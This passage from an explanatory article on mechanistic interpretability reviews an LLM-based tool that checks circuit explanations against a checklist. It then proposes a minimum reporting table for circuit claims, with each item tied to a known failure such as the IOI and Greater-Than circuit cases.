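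*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) tests a quicker approach, a tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation includes evidence for each item on a checklist. A toy explanation of IOI met most of the items, but it lacked repeated runs from different starting points and a check of what happens when two components tie during pruning. The tool only detects whether the text reports a test, so a badly run test could still pass. Lan and colleagues warn against treating any checklist as a definitive test of quality.

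New proposals continue to appear. In November 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues) offered five more principles, based partly on similar problems in neuroscience. For now, a common reporting format would probably help more than another scale, because readers could apply the weights or thresholds that suit their purpose.

### A minimum report for a circuit claim

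Each item below would have exposed a problem that researchers have already encountered.

| What to report | Why |
| --- | --- |
| The exact claim: components or algorithm, and which model, prompts and outputs it covers | Extra mentions of Mary refuted the rule proposed for IOI, but not the list of heads |
| The full test: units, ablation, token positions, averaging, prompt pairs and code | The same IOI circuit scored from below 0% to above 100%, and Gao and Gao's first replacement prompts leaked information |
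| Scores for the empty circuit and for random circuits of the same size, under the same ablation | Gao and Gao's named heads scored −0.88 in one test, but random heads scored −0.79 |
| Uncapped scores, with results for the model's mistakes shown separately | The IOI circuit matched about 99% of the model's choices but only 15% of its mistakes |
| Size in nodes and edges, and the kind of minimality tested | Shi and colleagues removed about half the edges of the Greater-Than circuit without losing faithfulness |
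| Completeness under a search for damaging knockouts | Random knockouts of the IOI circuit showed small gaps, but a greedy search found one of 87% |
| Circuits from at least three searches on fresh prompts, and the number of searches tried | In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from the same word-frequency band |
| Transfer to new kinds of prompt, and the worst cases found | An entity-binding circuit fell from 0.93 to 0.27 when the question concerned a different box |
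| Interventions on each claimed role in the full model | Steering neurons labelled "state" didn't change Llama's top answer |
| Confidence intervals that allow for stopping early | Asiaee found that some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support |
| The main assumptions, and a result that would refute the claim | Causal interventions supported the coset explanation in a network where it couldn't be true |
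| A direct test of any planned use | More faithful circuits were worse guides to pruning in one of Seth and colleagues' experiments |

For each item, authors should report both the test they used and the value they obtained, following the rule in Mechanistic Validity's *Criteria*. If they didn't run a test, they should write "not tested" and narrow the claim to match. The first four items need little extra computation, so even a short paper can include them. Searches for damaging knockouts and worst-case prompts need much more computation, and matter most for claims that the circuit is complete or safe to rely on with unfamiliar inputs.
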